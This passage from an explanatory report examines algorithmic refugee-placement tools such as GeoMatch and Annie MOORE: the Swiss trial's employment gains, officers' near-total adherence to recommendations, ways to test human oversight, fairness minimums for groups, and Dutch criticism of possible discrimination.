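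The estimate leaves out the cost of developing the software and connecting it to the government's systems. If that cost were a hypothetical CHF 1 million, the government would have to use the software for about 760 adults to recover it. At the trial's pace, that would take a little over a year if every case received an optimized recommendation. The estimate also assumes that refugees who find work don't take jobs from other people looking for work. The trial was too small and too spread out to test this.

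Even with these gaps, the tool compares well with other ways of helping refugees find work. A Danish reform that added about 430 hours of language teaching raised full-time employment by an average of 4.2 percentage points over 18 years. German courses of 600 hours raised employment by about five points after one year. A Swedish program that combined language teaching, work practice and job-search help raised it by 15 points and cost about CHF 2,400 per person. An Italian program with mentoring and paid internships raised it by 10 points and cost about CHF 3,000 per person. In the Swiss trial, the comparable figure for individual adults was 4.6 points after three years.

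These studies measured different groups at different times, so the ranking is approximate. The software is cheap because it changes a decision the government has to make anyway. It doesn't teach refugees German, and Bansak and colleagues caution against using their result to argue for replacing language courses.

### How far can the result be trusted?

The trial has a much stronger design than any backtest, but the people who ran it also built the tool. They posted the results as a preprint, before publication in a journal. They declare no competing interests and say the Swiss government did not pay them to develop or operate GeoMatch. The funders included Google.org and the Rockefeller Foundation, both mentioned in the headline of IBTimes UK's *Google and Rockefeller Helped Fund the Stanford AI* (2026). The researchers say the funders had no part in designing the study or analyzing the data.

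Because the trial was blinded and used register data, the developers had little room to influence the outcomes, but they had more freedom in choosing which results to emphasize. They registered their analysis plan in March 2023, more than three years after the trial began but before they received the employment data, so they couldn't have picked the main outcome after seeing the results. The plan doesn't rule this out for the larger effects reported for later arrivals and for the 36th month.

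The target of 2,000 cases came from an agreement with the Swiss authorities, and nobody had calculated how many cases the trial would need to detect a realistic gain. A trial of this size could easily have missed a true effect of about two points. Trials that only just reach significance also tend to overestimate the effect, which is another reason to treat the 2.2-point estimate cautiously.

An outside team could check much of this. The researchers promise to release their code on publication, and others can apply to the Swiss government for the data. *Policies for Refugee Integration* (Hainmueller 2026) surveys causal evidence from high-income countries, but it wouldn't settle the matter because Hainmueller is also the trial's corresponding author.

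### Would a better version do more?

The developers call the trial a conservative test, and several of their reasons are convincing. They point out that the Swiss register had gaps, nationality quotas applied, half of the slots were reserved for the comparison group, and they kept the original method throughout. The optimizer could also choose only between cantons, not towns, and several small cantons received less than 1 percent of placements.

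Removing any of these limits could increase the gain. But the quotas are government policy, so Switzerland couldn't use a version that ignored them. The low employment rate, by contrast, makes a small gain hard to detect, but it doesn't mean the trial underestimated the gain.

Some conditions in Switzerland also favored the tool. The existing procedure was close to random, few refugees left their first canton, and officers followed 97 percent of the recommendations.

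The researchers said in their plan that any gain would be a "lower bound" for less constrained versions, and that finding no gain wouldn't rule out success with a better version. That is logically fair, but it means that no result from this trial could have counted against the approach in general. Testing whether the newer methods do better would take another trial.

### Why the trial found less than the backtest

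The backtest in the *Science* paper predicted that employment would be 11 percentage points higher at about three years. The closest figure from the trial is a 4.6-point rise among individual adults in the 36th month, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.5, entirely below the predicted gain. Bansak and colleagues describe the rise as roughly half of the prediction, although it is closer to 42 percent.

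The gap looks even larger in relative terms, since the backtest predicted a 73 percent increase and the trial found about 10 percent. Most of that difference comes from the higher starting level in the trial, where about 45 percent of adults in the comparison group had a job in the 36th month, three times the share in the 2013 group.

The two also tested different systems. The backtest had no nationality quotas, so the program could send French speakers to French-speaking cantons and build on existing communities. It also placed a whole year's arrivals at once and had more information about each person. These are good reasons to expect less from the real tool, but anyone who budgeted for the 11 points would have fallen far short of them.

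A fairer comparison uses the deployed model's own forecast for the people in the trial. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a 3.0 percentage point increase in the share of time spent in work, and the trial found an increase of 3.9 points. The winner's curse therefore doesn't seem to have inflated this forecast, though the trial's estimate is too imprecise to be sure. The forecast for 2020 and 2021 was wrong because conditions had changed, so a better correction for the winner's curse wouldn't have fixed it.

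### What this means for other countries

The Netherlands, the United States and Canada have also had pilots, but as of September 2026 all published estimates of employment gains outside the Swiss trial came from backtests. The time savings reported by HIAS and Global Refuge don't show that more refugees found work.

The Swiss result is hard to apply to the American agencies. The agencies measure employment after 90 days, when the two Swiss groups were still doing equally well. American refugees find work much faster, so a gain might appear sooner there, or a good match might matter less because refugees are under pressure to take any available job. An American trial would need to follow people for longer than 90 days to find out. It would also need models suited to current arrivals, who are almost all South African.

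## Do officers decide, or confirm what they are shown?

Swiss officers nearly always accepted the canton on their screen, whether the optimizer had picked it or a computer had drawn it at random. Bansak and colleagues report that 96.5 percent of cases with an optimized recommendation went to the displayed canton, as did 97.3 percent of those with a random one. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.37). Officers overrode about 35 of the 1,001 optimized recommendations and 27 of the 999 random ones.

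High adherence can mean that officers follow advice, or that they would have made the same choice anyway. The random half of the cases makes the second explanation unlikely. The optimizer and the random draw, choosing separately, agreed on the canton in less than a tenth of the comparison cases, and an officer with a firm opinion about the best canton would also have agreed with the draw only occasionally. Yet officers accepted the randomly drawn canton 97 percent of the time. They were therefore accepting any canton they had no objection to, rather than choosing one themselves and checking whether the recommendation matched.

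The officers also did not catch the weaker job matches. If they could tell where a refugee would find work, they should have rejected the random cantons more often than the optimized ones, but they rejected the random ones slightly less often. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, even allowing for chance, they rejected random cantons at most 0.7 percentage points more often. It would be unfair to blame the officers, since the register had no information about a person's schooling, trade or French.

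Many of the reasons officers recorded for overriding the software, such as family ties, reunification rules or medical needs, had little to do with the employment forecast. An officer with such a reason would have sent the family to the same canton whatever the screen showed.

Overrides also became more common. Officers followed 95.6 percent of the optimized recommendations in 2022 and 2023, which implies about 98 percent in the two years before. Over the same period, the number of trial cases roughly doubled, from about 33 a month to 69. If busy officers simply clicked "accept", the override rate should have fallen. But busy officers may also screen less carefully, so that more families with ties reach the tool and their placements need correcting later. Some of the increase may also be chance, since the counts are small, with about 8 overrides in the earlier period and 27 in the later one.

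### Two explanations for the 97 percent

One explanation is that officers rubber-stamp whatever the screen shows. The screen made this easy because the canton was already filled in, and officers had to write a justification only if they rejected it. Rubber-stamping would also produce the equal rates in the two groups.

The other explanation is that officers had already used their judgment during the screening, before the tool displayed anything, and had nothing left to add. They had removed the cases with a binding family tie or medical need. The old procedure had also assigned the remaining free cases almost at random, so an officer who accepted a randomly drawn canton was doing much the same job as before.

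How much officers seem to decide therefore depends on which cases one counts. Of every 100 adults whom officers placed through the fast-track procedure, about 33 were free cases. If all 33 had gone through the tool, officers would have left its recommendation in place for about 32 of them and overridden it for about one. They would have placed the other 67 adults without it. That is a much smaller role for the software than "97 percent" suggests, although the ties and rules that settled most of those 67 placements also left officers little freedom.

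The trial can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict high adherence and equal rates in the two groups. Its records leave out the cases that officers screened out and don't show how many family ties or medical needs officers missed. The roughly 62 overrides show that someone read the files at least some of the time. That number would be reassuring if there were only 65 such problems to find, but alarming if there were 300, because officers would then have missed most of them.

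Officers saw the same screen in both groups. This blinding makes the employment result credible, but it also means nobody can compare how officers treat an algorithm's advice with how they treat a colleague's.

In most cases, it seems more likely that officers accepted recommendations because they had nothing left to add. This explanation doesn't assume that staff were careless, and it fits what is known of the old procedure. But officers might still miss a bad recommendation, because people who accept many harmless suggestions in a row get very little practice at spotting bad ones.

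### What is known about the other agencies

The published adherence figures cover only the 2,000 Swiss cases, but GeoMatch has made recommendations for more than 9,000 refugees and asylum seekers in Switzerland and the United States, according to Stanford Impact Labs. Comparable figures for HIAS, Global Refuge and COA are hard to find.

Stanford Impact Labs writes that staff at Global Refuge add their own knowledge and make the final decision, but it doesn't report how often they override the software. It does report that employees at resettlement agencies feel more confident in their decisions. This could mean that the decisions have improved or that employees have begun to trust the software too much, and a survey of confidence can't show which. Even a high adherence rate at Global Refuge would be difficult to interpret, because the developers built the staff's own habits into the tool,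 so officers who followed its recommendations would partly be following those habits.

At HIAS, an override rate would depend on the order in which officers work. If an officer places the difficult families by hand before running Annie MOORE, none of those placements would count as overrides. If another officer runs the program first and then moves the same families, the final placements would be the same, but many would count as overrides.

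COA has promised to count how many of the software's recommendations its staff follow, but its entry in the Algorithm Register contains no results. The 79 percent that Tweede Kamer records for 2022 is how often COA followed the regional advice that its own employees had written before the pilot.

A Dutch adherence rate would also need careful interpretation. In the procedure that Alajak and colleagues describe, if the interviewing employee adds nothing to GeoMatch's three regions, the person who makes the final choice can only pick one of the program's. Suppose employees add three regions to half of the lists and none to the other half, and the person choosing picks at random. They would pick a GeoMatch region every time from the short lists and half the time from the long ones, so COA would report 75 percent adherence even though nobody had paid attention to the advice. To interpret the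 real figure, a reader would need to know how often employees add regions and how often the final choice is one of theirs.

In Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, two of the researchers behind the Dutch documents study say that human oversight "is eliminated altogether". This claim goes further than their own paper, which describes one person adding regions and another making the choice. The documents support a narrower criticism, that staff can't see why the program listed a region. Because the study contains no interviews with COA's employees, it can show what they are allowed to see, but not whether they question the list or pass it on unquestioned.

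### Automation bias and the freedom to disagree

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. It can lead someone to follow wrong advice even though the evidence against it is in plain sight, or to overlook a problem because the computer gave no warning.

With a tool like Annie MOORE, the greater danger is probably that an officer will overlook a problem. The red warnings are useful, but an officer who gets used to them may start to treat the lack of a warning as approval. In the invented case of Omar and Rima, the tile for office E would have shown no warning about the child's wheelchair.

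Automation bias depends on officials' working conditions as well as their character. Alajak and colleagues cite Virginia Eubanks's 2018 research on welfare caseworkers, who deferred to automated risk scores when they were short of time and had little real authority over the outcome. An official in that position may follow a score even when they know it is wrong.

An officer's final say means something only if the officer has time to read the file, some information that the tool doesn't have, and the authority to choose differently. Officers also need a stated reason for the recommendation, so that they have something to disagree with, and an assurance that disagreeing won't get them in trouble.

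| Condition | Annie MOORE at HIAS | GeoMatch in Switzerland | GeoMatch in the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About six free cases a week in fiscal 2017 | About 50 trial cases a month nationwide, alongside other placements | Not known |
| Information the tool lacks | Free-text notes and calls to local offices | The case file, without meeting the applicant | An interview with the refugee |
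| Authority | Can choose any office, even one that triggers a warning | Can choose another canton | Interviewer can add regions; on one account, someone else chooses |
| Reasons shown | Predicted jobs, and how a move changes the total | Probably only the canton's name | Three regions, without the charts of what drove the predictions |
| Effort of disagreeing | Dragging a tile | Writing an explanation | Recording a reason |

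HIAS does best on most of these. A Swiss officer has the authority to disagree but, apart from family and medical facts, has very little basis for doing so. COA's interviewers know the refugee better than anyone else in the three systems but know almost nothing about how the program produced its list.

Requiring officers to explain overrides revealed that many of the Swiss overrides concerned families and illness. But if only overrides need an explanation, accepting recommendations is the easiest way to get through a pile of cases. An agency could offset this by also asking for one line on a random sample of accepted recommendations, such as "checked for relatives and treatment, found none".

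Nothing in the sources suggests that any of these agencies punishes staff for overriding the software, but pressure can be less direct. In 2022, COA had a target of following its regional advice 80 percent of the time. Under a similar target for GeoMatch, each override would slightly worsen someone's reported performance. According to Alajak and colleagues, COA's project plan also promotes the algorithm as more objective than employees' own assessments and intuition. An employee who has heard that argument may hesitate to overrule the program on the basis of something a refugee said in an interview.

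### What happened when other officials got algorithmic advice?

Officials don't always defer to software. Bansak and colleagues mention two earlier randomized experiments in public agencies. In both, officials changed their decisions much less than the tools' designers might expect.

The closest comparison also comes from Switzerland, where Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009, *Targeting labour market programmes*) tested a system that predicted how each unemployed person would do after each available training or work program, and suggested the best one. Half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices, chosen at random, received the predictions. These caseworkers kept full discretion and largely ignored the advice. The researchers concluded that caseworkers would need stronger incentives to use such a system.

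Swiss employment caseworkers mostly disregarded statistical recommendations, while Swiss placement officers later accepted 97 percent of theirs. The tools were similar in kind, but the officials had different jobs. An employment caseworker meets the client and has opinions about which courses are good, whereas a placement officer at the SEM has a file, a list of open slots and no reason to prefer Aargau to Lucerne. This contrast is the best outside support for the view that placement officers accepted the recommended cantons because they had nothing to add. The support is indirect, because the two experiments took place more than ten years apart and differed in many other ways.

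The other experiment, reported in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai et al., 2023), covered pretrial hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a random draw decided whether the judge received a risk score for the arrested person. Overall, the scores made little difference to the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) later analyzed data from this experiment and found that the score's recommendations didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than the judge's, so the judge had little reason to rely on it more.

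Neither experiment shows whether a particular override helps. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using American bail decisions. About nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The remaining tenth did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information it didn't have and to react less to striking but unhelpful details.

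If that result also applies to placement, officers should do better when they override the software because of a fact than because of a hunch. The software doesn't know that a refugee has a relative in Geneva or needs weekly treatment at a particular hospital. A feeling that young men do well in Zurich is a guess about a pattern in the employment records, and the software has records of far more cases than an officer can remember. This is a reasonable expectation rather than a finding, because bail decisions differ greatly from refugee placement.

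Staff can also notice when a computer is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child maltreatment hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to display some incorrect risk scores. Call screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could check the score against the details of the call. A Swiss officer looking at the name of a canton has no similar way to check the employment forecast.

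### Would more overrides do any harm?

The Swiss results suggest that officers could override many recommendations without losing much of the gain from better matching, a loss that agencies sometimes worry about. Going to the canton GeoMatch recommended raised the share of months in work by about 2.5 percentage points. If overrides were arbitrary and each one lost this whole average gain, the trial's override rate of 3.5 percent would mean a loss across all cases of 0.035 × 2.5, or about 0.09 points. If officers overrode one recommendation in five, the loss would be 0.5 points.

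If an officer overrides a recommendation and the average gain is lost, each adult in the case works about 27 fewer days over three years. That seems a small loss if it keeps a patient near a specialist or an elderly mother near her daughter. But the gain varies a lot between refugees. For some, the recommended canton may be only slightly better than the next one, while for others it may be the only place with much chance of a job. An override also uses up a slot in another canton that a later refugee might have needed more.

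These sums are a reason not to press officers to follow the recommendations more often. They are also a reason to show officers the size of the loss from an override, as HIAS's screen does, so that officers can override freely when the loss is small and think harder when it is large. Such scores were kept off the screen in the Swiss trial, where they would have undone the blinding, but an agency using the tool routinely doesn't have that reason to hide them.

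The trial can't show whether the Swiss overrides helped anyone, because there were too few of them and the benefit of living near a hospital or a sister might not appear in employment records.

### How to find out whether the check is real

An agency could plant errors to test how well its officers review recommendations. Colleagues would prepare cases where the recommendation conflicts with something in the file, such as a recommended canton far from the clinic where the person is regularly treated. They would mix these cases into the normal work and count how many the officers catch. A supervisor would stop any case the officers missed before it affected a real family.

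A small test would be enough to show whether officers catch most errors or only a few. If they caught 36 of 40 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 77 and 96 percent; if they caught only four, it would probably be between 4 and 23 percent. With one planted error in every 20 cases, an agency working at the pace of the Swiss trial would need about 16 months. It could finish sooner by running some of the test on old files in a training session, but officers who know they are being tested will look more carefully than usual.

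The trial's random recommendations didn't test whether officers catch visible errors. A randomly drawn canton is usually a poorer match for employment, but nothing in the file contradicts the recommendation.

Planted errors measure whether officers pay attention. To learn whether their judgment adds anything, an agency could give them information that the tool lacks. In Switzerland the obvious choice is how well a refugee speaks French, German or Italian, which the register doesn't record. The SEM could collect this for every free case, show it to officers for a random half, and let them cite it as a reason for an override. If officers then moved French speakers to French-speaking cantons with open slots, and those refugees worked more than French speakers in the other half, the officers' discretion would have proved useful. If officers still accepted 97 percent of the recommendations, it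 would be much harder to argue that they had done so before only because they lacked information.

Another option is to have the officer pick a place, then see the recommendation, then make a final decision. The number of changed choices measures how strongly the software influences officers, which an adherence rate can't do. This would be pointless for most Swiss free cases, where the officer's first choice would be close to a guess. It would suit COA well, because employees there have just interviewed the refugee, and they used to write a regional recommendation without software. The pilot shows employees the three GeoMatch regions before they write anything, so COA can't compare their independent recommendations with GeoMatch's.

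An easier check would use only existing records. In 5.4 percent of the Swiss comparison cases, about 54, someone in the case lived outside the first canton at some point in the following three years. An auditor could read those files and count how many already mentioned a close relative or a treatment elsewhere on the day of placement. In each of those, the officer would have accepted the canton despite a reason in the file to override it.

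## Whose interests does the recommendation serve, and who can lose by it?

According to Bansak and colleagues, the SEM chose the goal for the Swiss software, which is to maximize the share of months that adults work in their first three years. It also selected the facts the model could use. An officer reviewing a case sees one recommended canton and can reject it for that person. If the officer sends a student to a canton with a suitable course, the software still doesn't count studying toward its goal when it places the next thousand people. Officers changed about 3 percent of the recommendations, while the choice of goal affected every optimized one.

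### What counts as success?

American agencies had little choice about which outcome the software should aim to improve. The Refugee Act of 1980 requires yearly audits of how refugees are integrating, and employment 90 days after arrival is the only integration outcome the country tracks systematically, as Freund, Lykouris and colleagues (2023) note in *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment*. In the Netherlands, Alajak and colleagues found that the tool's technical documentation defines refugees as employed if they had any job in any of their first 12 months in municipal housing.

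These measures can favor different places for the same person. Suppose a refugee could go to town P or town Q and would move into housing on arrival in either. In P she would start a packing job in the third month, lose it after four months and find nothing else. In Q she would study the language for a year and then work for two years.

| Measure | Town P | Town Q | Better town |
|---|---|---|---|
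| In work after 90 days (United States) | Yes | No | P |
| Any job in the first 12 months (Netherlands) | Yes | No | P |
| Share of 36 months in work (Switzerland) | 4 of 36, or 11% | 24 of 36, or 67% | Q |

The Swiss measure is the best of these for judging whether a placement worked, but it takes three years to produce a result. A 90-day measure gives quick feedback about something less important.

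The Dutch documentation describes its measure as a "medium-term" outcome that supports lasting success. Alajak and colleagues object that a single day's work would count. They contrast the measure with the Dutch statistics office's well-being monitor, which requires at least 12 hours a week for six months. COA aimed for the project to raise first-year employment by four percentage points, or one-third, which implies a rise from about 12 to 16 percent. It could reach that target with short temporary jobs alone.

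None of the measures includes wages or working conditions. Even the Swiss one counts every month within a period of employment reported by an employer, so a month of part-time work counts the same as a month of full-time work. A young adult who spends three years at school scores zero. If Rima, the chemistry teacher in the earlier example, spent a year requalifying, her placement would score lower than if she had spent it working in a hotel kitchen.

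The goals also leave out health, safety and the family's well-being. Placing a child near a good school, or a frightened family far from someone who has threatened them, doesn't raise the program's score. A constraint can rule out a place that lacks a necessary service, but it can't rank one acceptable place above another, so that judgment still depends on the officer.

GeoMatch's stated goal is narrower than that of the Dutch placement policy that began in 2016. The policy aimed to place refugees where their chances of work, education or both were greatest, according to WODC's research summary on refugees' housing, *Een passende plek voor statushouders?* (2024). *Regionale plaatsing vergunninghouders en kans op werk* (2018), a background document by CPB, the government's economic policy bureau, explains that staff placed people who wanted to study where there were suitable courses, not where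 they were most likely to find work. The Algorithm Register gives GeoMatch's aim as the greatest chance of paid work. A refugee who already has a place on a course can still rely on COA's rules, but one who only hopes to study probably depends on the interviewer adding a region to the list.

### Whose job counts within a family?

The Dutch version scores a family by the chance that at least one member finds work. Alajak and colleagues argue that this can hide differences between men and women, as a simple example shows. Suppose a husband has a 60 percent chance of finding a job and his wife has a 10 percent chance. A region that raises his chance by ten percentage points raises the family's score by nine, but a region that raises hers by ten raises the score by only four, because in most cases he would have found work anyway.

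The Dutch rule favors whichever partner is more employable, which in practice is usually the man. The Swiss rule averages the adults' scores, so it counts a ten-point gain equally for either partner. An agency that wants to help refugee women into work should therefore think carefully before choosing the Dutch rule.

### How a higher total can leave a group worse off

Groups can lose out in a similar way. Freund and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of 50 refugees and two locations with 50 openings each. The table shows each person's chance of finding work.

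| | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Group B | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Everyone would do better in location 1. Sending someone to location 2 instead lowers the expected number of jobs by 0.20 if they are from group A, but by only 0.10 if they are from group B. The optimizer therefore gives every place in location 1 to group A.

| Arrangement | Group A in work | Group B in work | Total |
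|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 40 | 7.5 | 47.5 |
| Highest total | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Location 1 reserved for group B | 35 | 10 | 45 |

Compared with random placement, optimizing produces 2.5 more jobs overall, but group B gets a third fewer. An officer could check all 100 cases and find nothing wrong, because the loss is visible only when someone compares the groups.

The optimizer sometimes favors people with worse prospects. In the earlier example with places X and Y, it gave the better place to the family with the lower scores because that family would have lost more by going elsewhere. Group B loses here because its members do badly everywhere, so the better location helps them only a little.

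### Setting a minimum for each group

Freund and colleagues propose a way to limit such losses. An agency first decides which groups to protect and sets a minimum for each one. The placements are fair, by this definition, if

α(g) ≥ O(g) for every group g

Here α(g) is the group's average predicted employment score and O(g) is its minimum. The minimums have to be ones that a planner who knew all the arrivals in advance could meet together. The paper leaves the choice of groups and minimums to policymakers, and tests three rules for setting them:

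- **No worse than random.** Each group's minimum is the average it would get from random placement.
- **A fair share, used well.** Each group gets openings everywhere in proportion to its size. Its minimum is the best average it could achieve with those openings.
- **The highest floor.** Every group has the same minimum, set as high as possible while still allowing every group to reach it.

A group of two people, with one opening in each of two towns, shows how the first two rules differ. One person has a 30 percent chance of work in the first town and 10 percent in the second, and the other has the reverse. Random placement gives them an average chance of 20 percent. Sending each person to the town where they have the better chance fills the same two openings and raises the average to 30 percent.

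In the example with groups A and B, both of those rules set the minimums at 0.80 and 0.15, because the members of each group are identical. The highest-floor rule sets a minimum of 0.20 for both groups, which group B can reach only if all its members go to location 1. The total then falls from 50 jobs, the highest possible, to 45. Whether the extra help for group B justifies losing five jobs is a political question that can't be settled with the formula.

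The researchers' first algorithm adds one term to the pricing method that reserves openings for later arrivals. If each case is one person, the program sends case i to the place with the highest value of

(1 + λ(g)) · v(i,l) − p(l)

As before, v(i,l) is the predicted score and p(l) is the price of an opening. The new term, λ(g), is zero for a group that will meet its minimum anyway and positive for one that needs help to meet it. Suppose the price is 0.22 in location 1 and zero in location 2, and λ is 1.5 for group B. The program then multiplies group B's scores by 2.5, so location 1 is worth 0.50 − 0.22 = 0.28 to its members and location 2 is worth 0.25, and they go to location 1. Group A's members go to location 2, which is worth 0.70 to them, because location 1 is worth only 0.90 − 0.22 = 0.68.

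The program calculates the prices and the λ values in advance by simulating possible arrivals. This works well for large groups, but in a group of only a few people, one or two bad placements can lower the average below the minimum. In the American data, 12 of the 26 countries of origin had only a few cases each.

A second, more cautious algorithm is designed for these small groups. It tracks whether each group is on course to meet its minimum. If a group is falling short, the algorithm sends its next member to the place where that person scores highest. It reserves a few openings in every location for this purpose and limits how many one group can use.

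### What does fairness cost?

Freund and colleagues tested both algorithms on 2016 data covering 1,175 American cases and 1,543 Dutch ones. They grouped the American cases by country of origin and the Dutch cases by age, then by education, and simulated 50 sets of arrivals. The table shows total predicted employment under the more cautious algorithm as a percentage of the best total possible in hindsight.

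| Method | Dutch, by age | Dutch, by education | American, by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 46 | 46 | 67 |
| Pricing method without minimums | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Minimum: no worse than random | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Minimum: fair share, used well | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Minimum: highest floor | 95 | 97 | 97 |

The largest loss from setting minimums was about three percentage points. Without minimums, the worst-off group sometimes received less than half of what the chosen rule required. With minimums, that group averaged at least 91 percent of its minimum in the Dutch tests under the first algorithm, and at least 92 percent in the American tests under the second.

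Making placements fairer between groups can reduce total employment only slightly, because two people may have almost the same amount to gain from a good place. Suppose one person has a predicted 70 percent chance of a job in the better town and 40 percent in the other, while someone from another group has 68 and 39 percent. If only one of them can go to the better town, the expected number of jobs between them is 1.09 if the first person goes and 1.08 if the second does. Sending the second person lowers the total by 0.01 and raises that person's chance of a job from 39 to 68 percent.

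The test also shows who is at risk from an ordinary optimizer. Nearly all groups did at least as well as they would have under random placement, except some small nationality groups in the United States. In the Netherlands, older refugees had less to gain than younger ones, and the two oldest groups fell well short of the highest floor. So the clear losses in the invented example seem uncommon in the real data, but the benefits are uneven.

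All these figures depend on the predicted scores being correct. In the Dutch data, the scores imply that the best arrangement would more than double employment compared with random placement, which is hard to believe given the modest gain in the Swiss trial. The estimate of how much employment is lost by requiring fairness comes from the same scores. If the model overestimates a group's chances of employment, that group could also meet its minimum on paper while its members remain out of work.

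The method also has practical limits. Each person can belong to only one group, so an agency that protects women and Eritreans separately can still neglect Eritrean women. Partners in a couple often belong to different groups. A group can also have a good average even if most of its members get poor results. Still, a loss of a few percent is small enough that an agency using this software should have to explain why it doesn't set minimums. Sjef van Grinsven of COA, whom the paper quotes, calls fairness "an absolute necessity" for an organization like his.

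### What do the Dutch documents show?

Alajak and colleagues studied the Dutch pilot with help from Follow the Money, an investigative journalism outlet. They obtained 35 documents through freedom-of-information requests between 2023 and 2025, and focused on COA's project plan, the Immigration Policy Lab's 104-page technical documentation, and an audit by the consulting firm Deloitte. They used close reading, a method from literary studies for examining how a text presents its subject and what it leaves out. They also attended a public conference where staff from COA and the lab answered questions.

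Their main evidence on discrimination comes from charts in the technical documentation, one for each of the 35 regions, that rank the facts that contributed most to the model's predictions. Age and the date of placement generally came near the top, and country of origin, language, gender and marital status also ranked highly. Previous work in particular industries ranked low. Even in Twente and the Eindhoven area, both known for technology, experience in automation and IT had less than a fifth of the influence of age or marital status.

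In a 2024 risk assessment, the consulting firm Berenschot noted that the model didn't use race, ethnicity or religion directly, but that country of birth and language could stand in for them. A report quoted by Utrecht University warned of "a high risk of discrimination". Deloitte found that the model was "fed more than it needs". The lab answers in the documentation that its type of model tolerates irrelevant facts and selects the useful ones itself. That may protect accuracy, but it doesn't justify collecting sensitive information that the model doesn't need.

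The lab estimates in its documentation that the tool would save the government €5.3 million a year through lower welfare spending and higher tax revenue. A footnote gives €4.5 million if the model leaves out sensitive facts such as religion and ethnicity. Alajak and colleagues conclude that ethnic profiling is central to the tool's business strategy. The figures don't support that conclusion, since about 85 percent of the projected savings remain without those facts. The lower figure probably also applies to the pilot version, given Berenschot's account of what the model used. But the footnote shows that somebody calculated the financial value of using religion and ethnicity, which is a good reason for COA to explain exactly which data it uses.

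### Is this evidence of discrimination?

The charts are weaker evidence than they look. A high rank means a fact helped predict who found work in one region. It doesn't show whether the fact raised or lowered anyone's score or changed which region the program recommended. Alajak and colleagues also treat it as a sign of bias that "male" appears in the charts and "female" doesn't, but a single yes-or-no field covers both, so "female" has no separate entry.

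Rare facts also tend to rank low. If two refugees in a hundred had worked in IT, that experience could completely change the forecast for those two but have little influence on the model overall, because the other 98 would be recorded as having no IT experience. The low rank therefore doesn't prove that the program ignores an IT worker's skills.

Using nationality can help a group or harm it. Suppose Eritreans have done much better in one region than another, perhaps because an employer there speaks their language, while Syrians have done equally well in both. A program that uses nationality can send more Eritreans to the region where they do better, without making the Syrians worse off. But if employers everywhere have avoided hiring them, Eritreans will have low scores in every region, like group B. The optimizer may then give the best openings to others, so that past prejudice leaves the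 Eritreans even worse off.

According to Utrecht University's account, Alajak says that people with fewer opportunities generally end up in areas with poor prospects. The method can produce this result, but it doesn't have to. The Dutch test by Freund and colleagues is somewhat reassuring about age and education, but it didn't group people by nationality, gender or marital status, so it can't resolve the study's main concerns.

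The paper's criticism of the training data is also only partly convincing. The lab left out refugees who had moved to another region because it couldn't tell which region to credit for a later job. About a fifth of refugees relocate, so a region where people struggle and leave could look better than it is. CPB's *Investeren in de arbeidsmarktintegratie van statushouders* found that people who moved to another municipality didn't end up with better job chances. This suggests that moving often didn't fix a bad match, but it doesn't show that excluding them was harmless.

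Alajak and colleagues acknowledge that they relied only on official documents and that refugees' voices are missing. Despite several requests, they never obtained the final list of facts the model uses. *Inventarislijst*, an inventory of the released documents, lists a version of the Deloitte audit as only partly public, and a journalist complained in a request to COA, *Woo-verzoek GeoMatch* (2025), that documents were missing from earlier releases. The study also has no employment results for people whom COA placed with GeoMatch, so it can't support the headline of the Follow the Money article, *Big data belooft statushouder betere baankans, maar tegenovergestelde blijkt* (Schot and Davidson, 2025), which claims that big data promised refugees better job prospects but the opposite happened.

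The study identifies a risk that COA should have to investigate, but doesn't establish that discrimination occurred. It argues that the government, not outside researchers, has to prove that such a system is safe. That seems right for a tool used on people who depend on the state for housing, especially in the Netherlands. Between 2005 and 2019, Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 43,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of flawed risk models. Many had a migration background.

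COA could answer much of the criticism with figures it already plans to collect. It could publish, by nationality and by sex, the average predicted score in the recommended regions and in the regions its staff would have chosen. It could also rerun the model without the disputed facts and count how many recommendations change. Later employment records would show whether any group had actually lost jobs.

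### Can anyone contest a recommendation?

Alajak and colleagues also argue that GeoMatch makes placements harder to challenge, because staff who don't see the charts can't spot a mistake in a suggestion. COA's instructions to staff give no clear guidance on how to tell refugees about the software. The agency's website explains that a computer combines their data with national statistics to estimate their chances of work in each region, but gives little detail about how this works or about any right to opt out.

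Under the older procedure, a refugee could at least ask why the interviewer had recommended a region. The interviewer could give a reason they both understood, such as a course or a cousin nearby. COA didn't always follow the recommendation, but the refugee had something specific to dispute. The documents can't show how often refugees objected under either procedure, or whether it helped. The loss of an explanation is still a real disadvantage to refugees, and COA could reduce it by showing staff the main reasons for each suggestion.

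### The developers' case

Bansak and colleagues stress that the Swiss quotas let the software change who goes to each canton, but not how many people go there. The nationality quotas protected Afghans and Turks from ending up mostly in the weaker cantons, but there were no quotas for women or older people. The Swiss trial found no sign that the software helped only a few people at everyone else's expense. But its tests compared all the optimized cases with all the others, and so few of the adults were women that a gain for men could hide a loss for women.

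The developers also compare the software with what it replaced. Switzerland placed free cases almost at random and ignored individual prospects, so that method deserves no special credit for fairness. Random placement failed many of the tests set by Freund and colleagues and left most people with lower chances of work. This argument is weaker in the Netherlands, where interviewers had considered work and education since 2016, so the software there should be compared with the staff's own advice.

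Bansak and colleagues also make the philosophical argument that refugees who knew nothing about their own circumstances would have reason to prefer the optimized system, because it offers better job prospects overall. That is a good reason for a government to adopt it, but it is less persuasive to a 55-year-old woman who knows her age and finds that most of the gains go to young men, or to someone who cares more about living near family than about finding work quickly.

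### What happens to the places that receive refugees?

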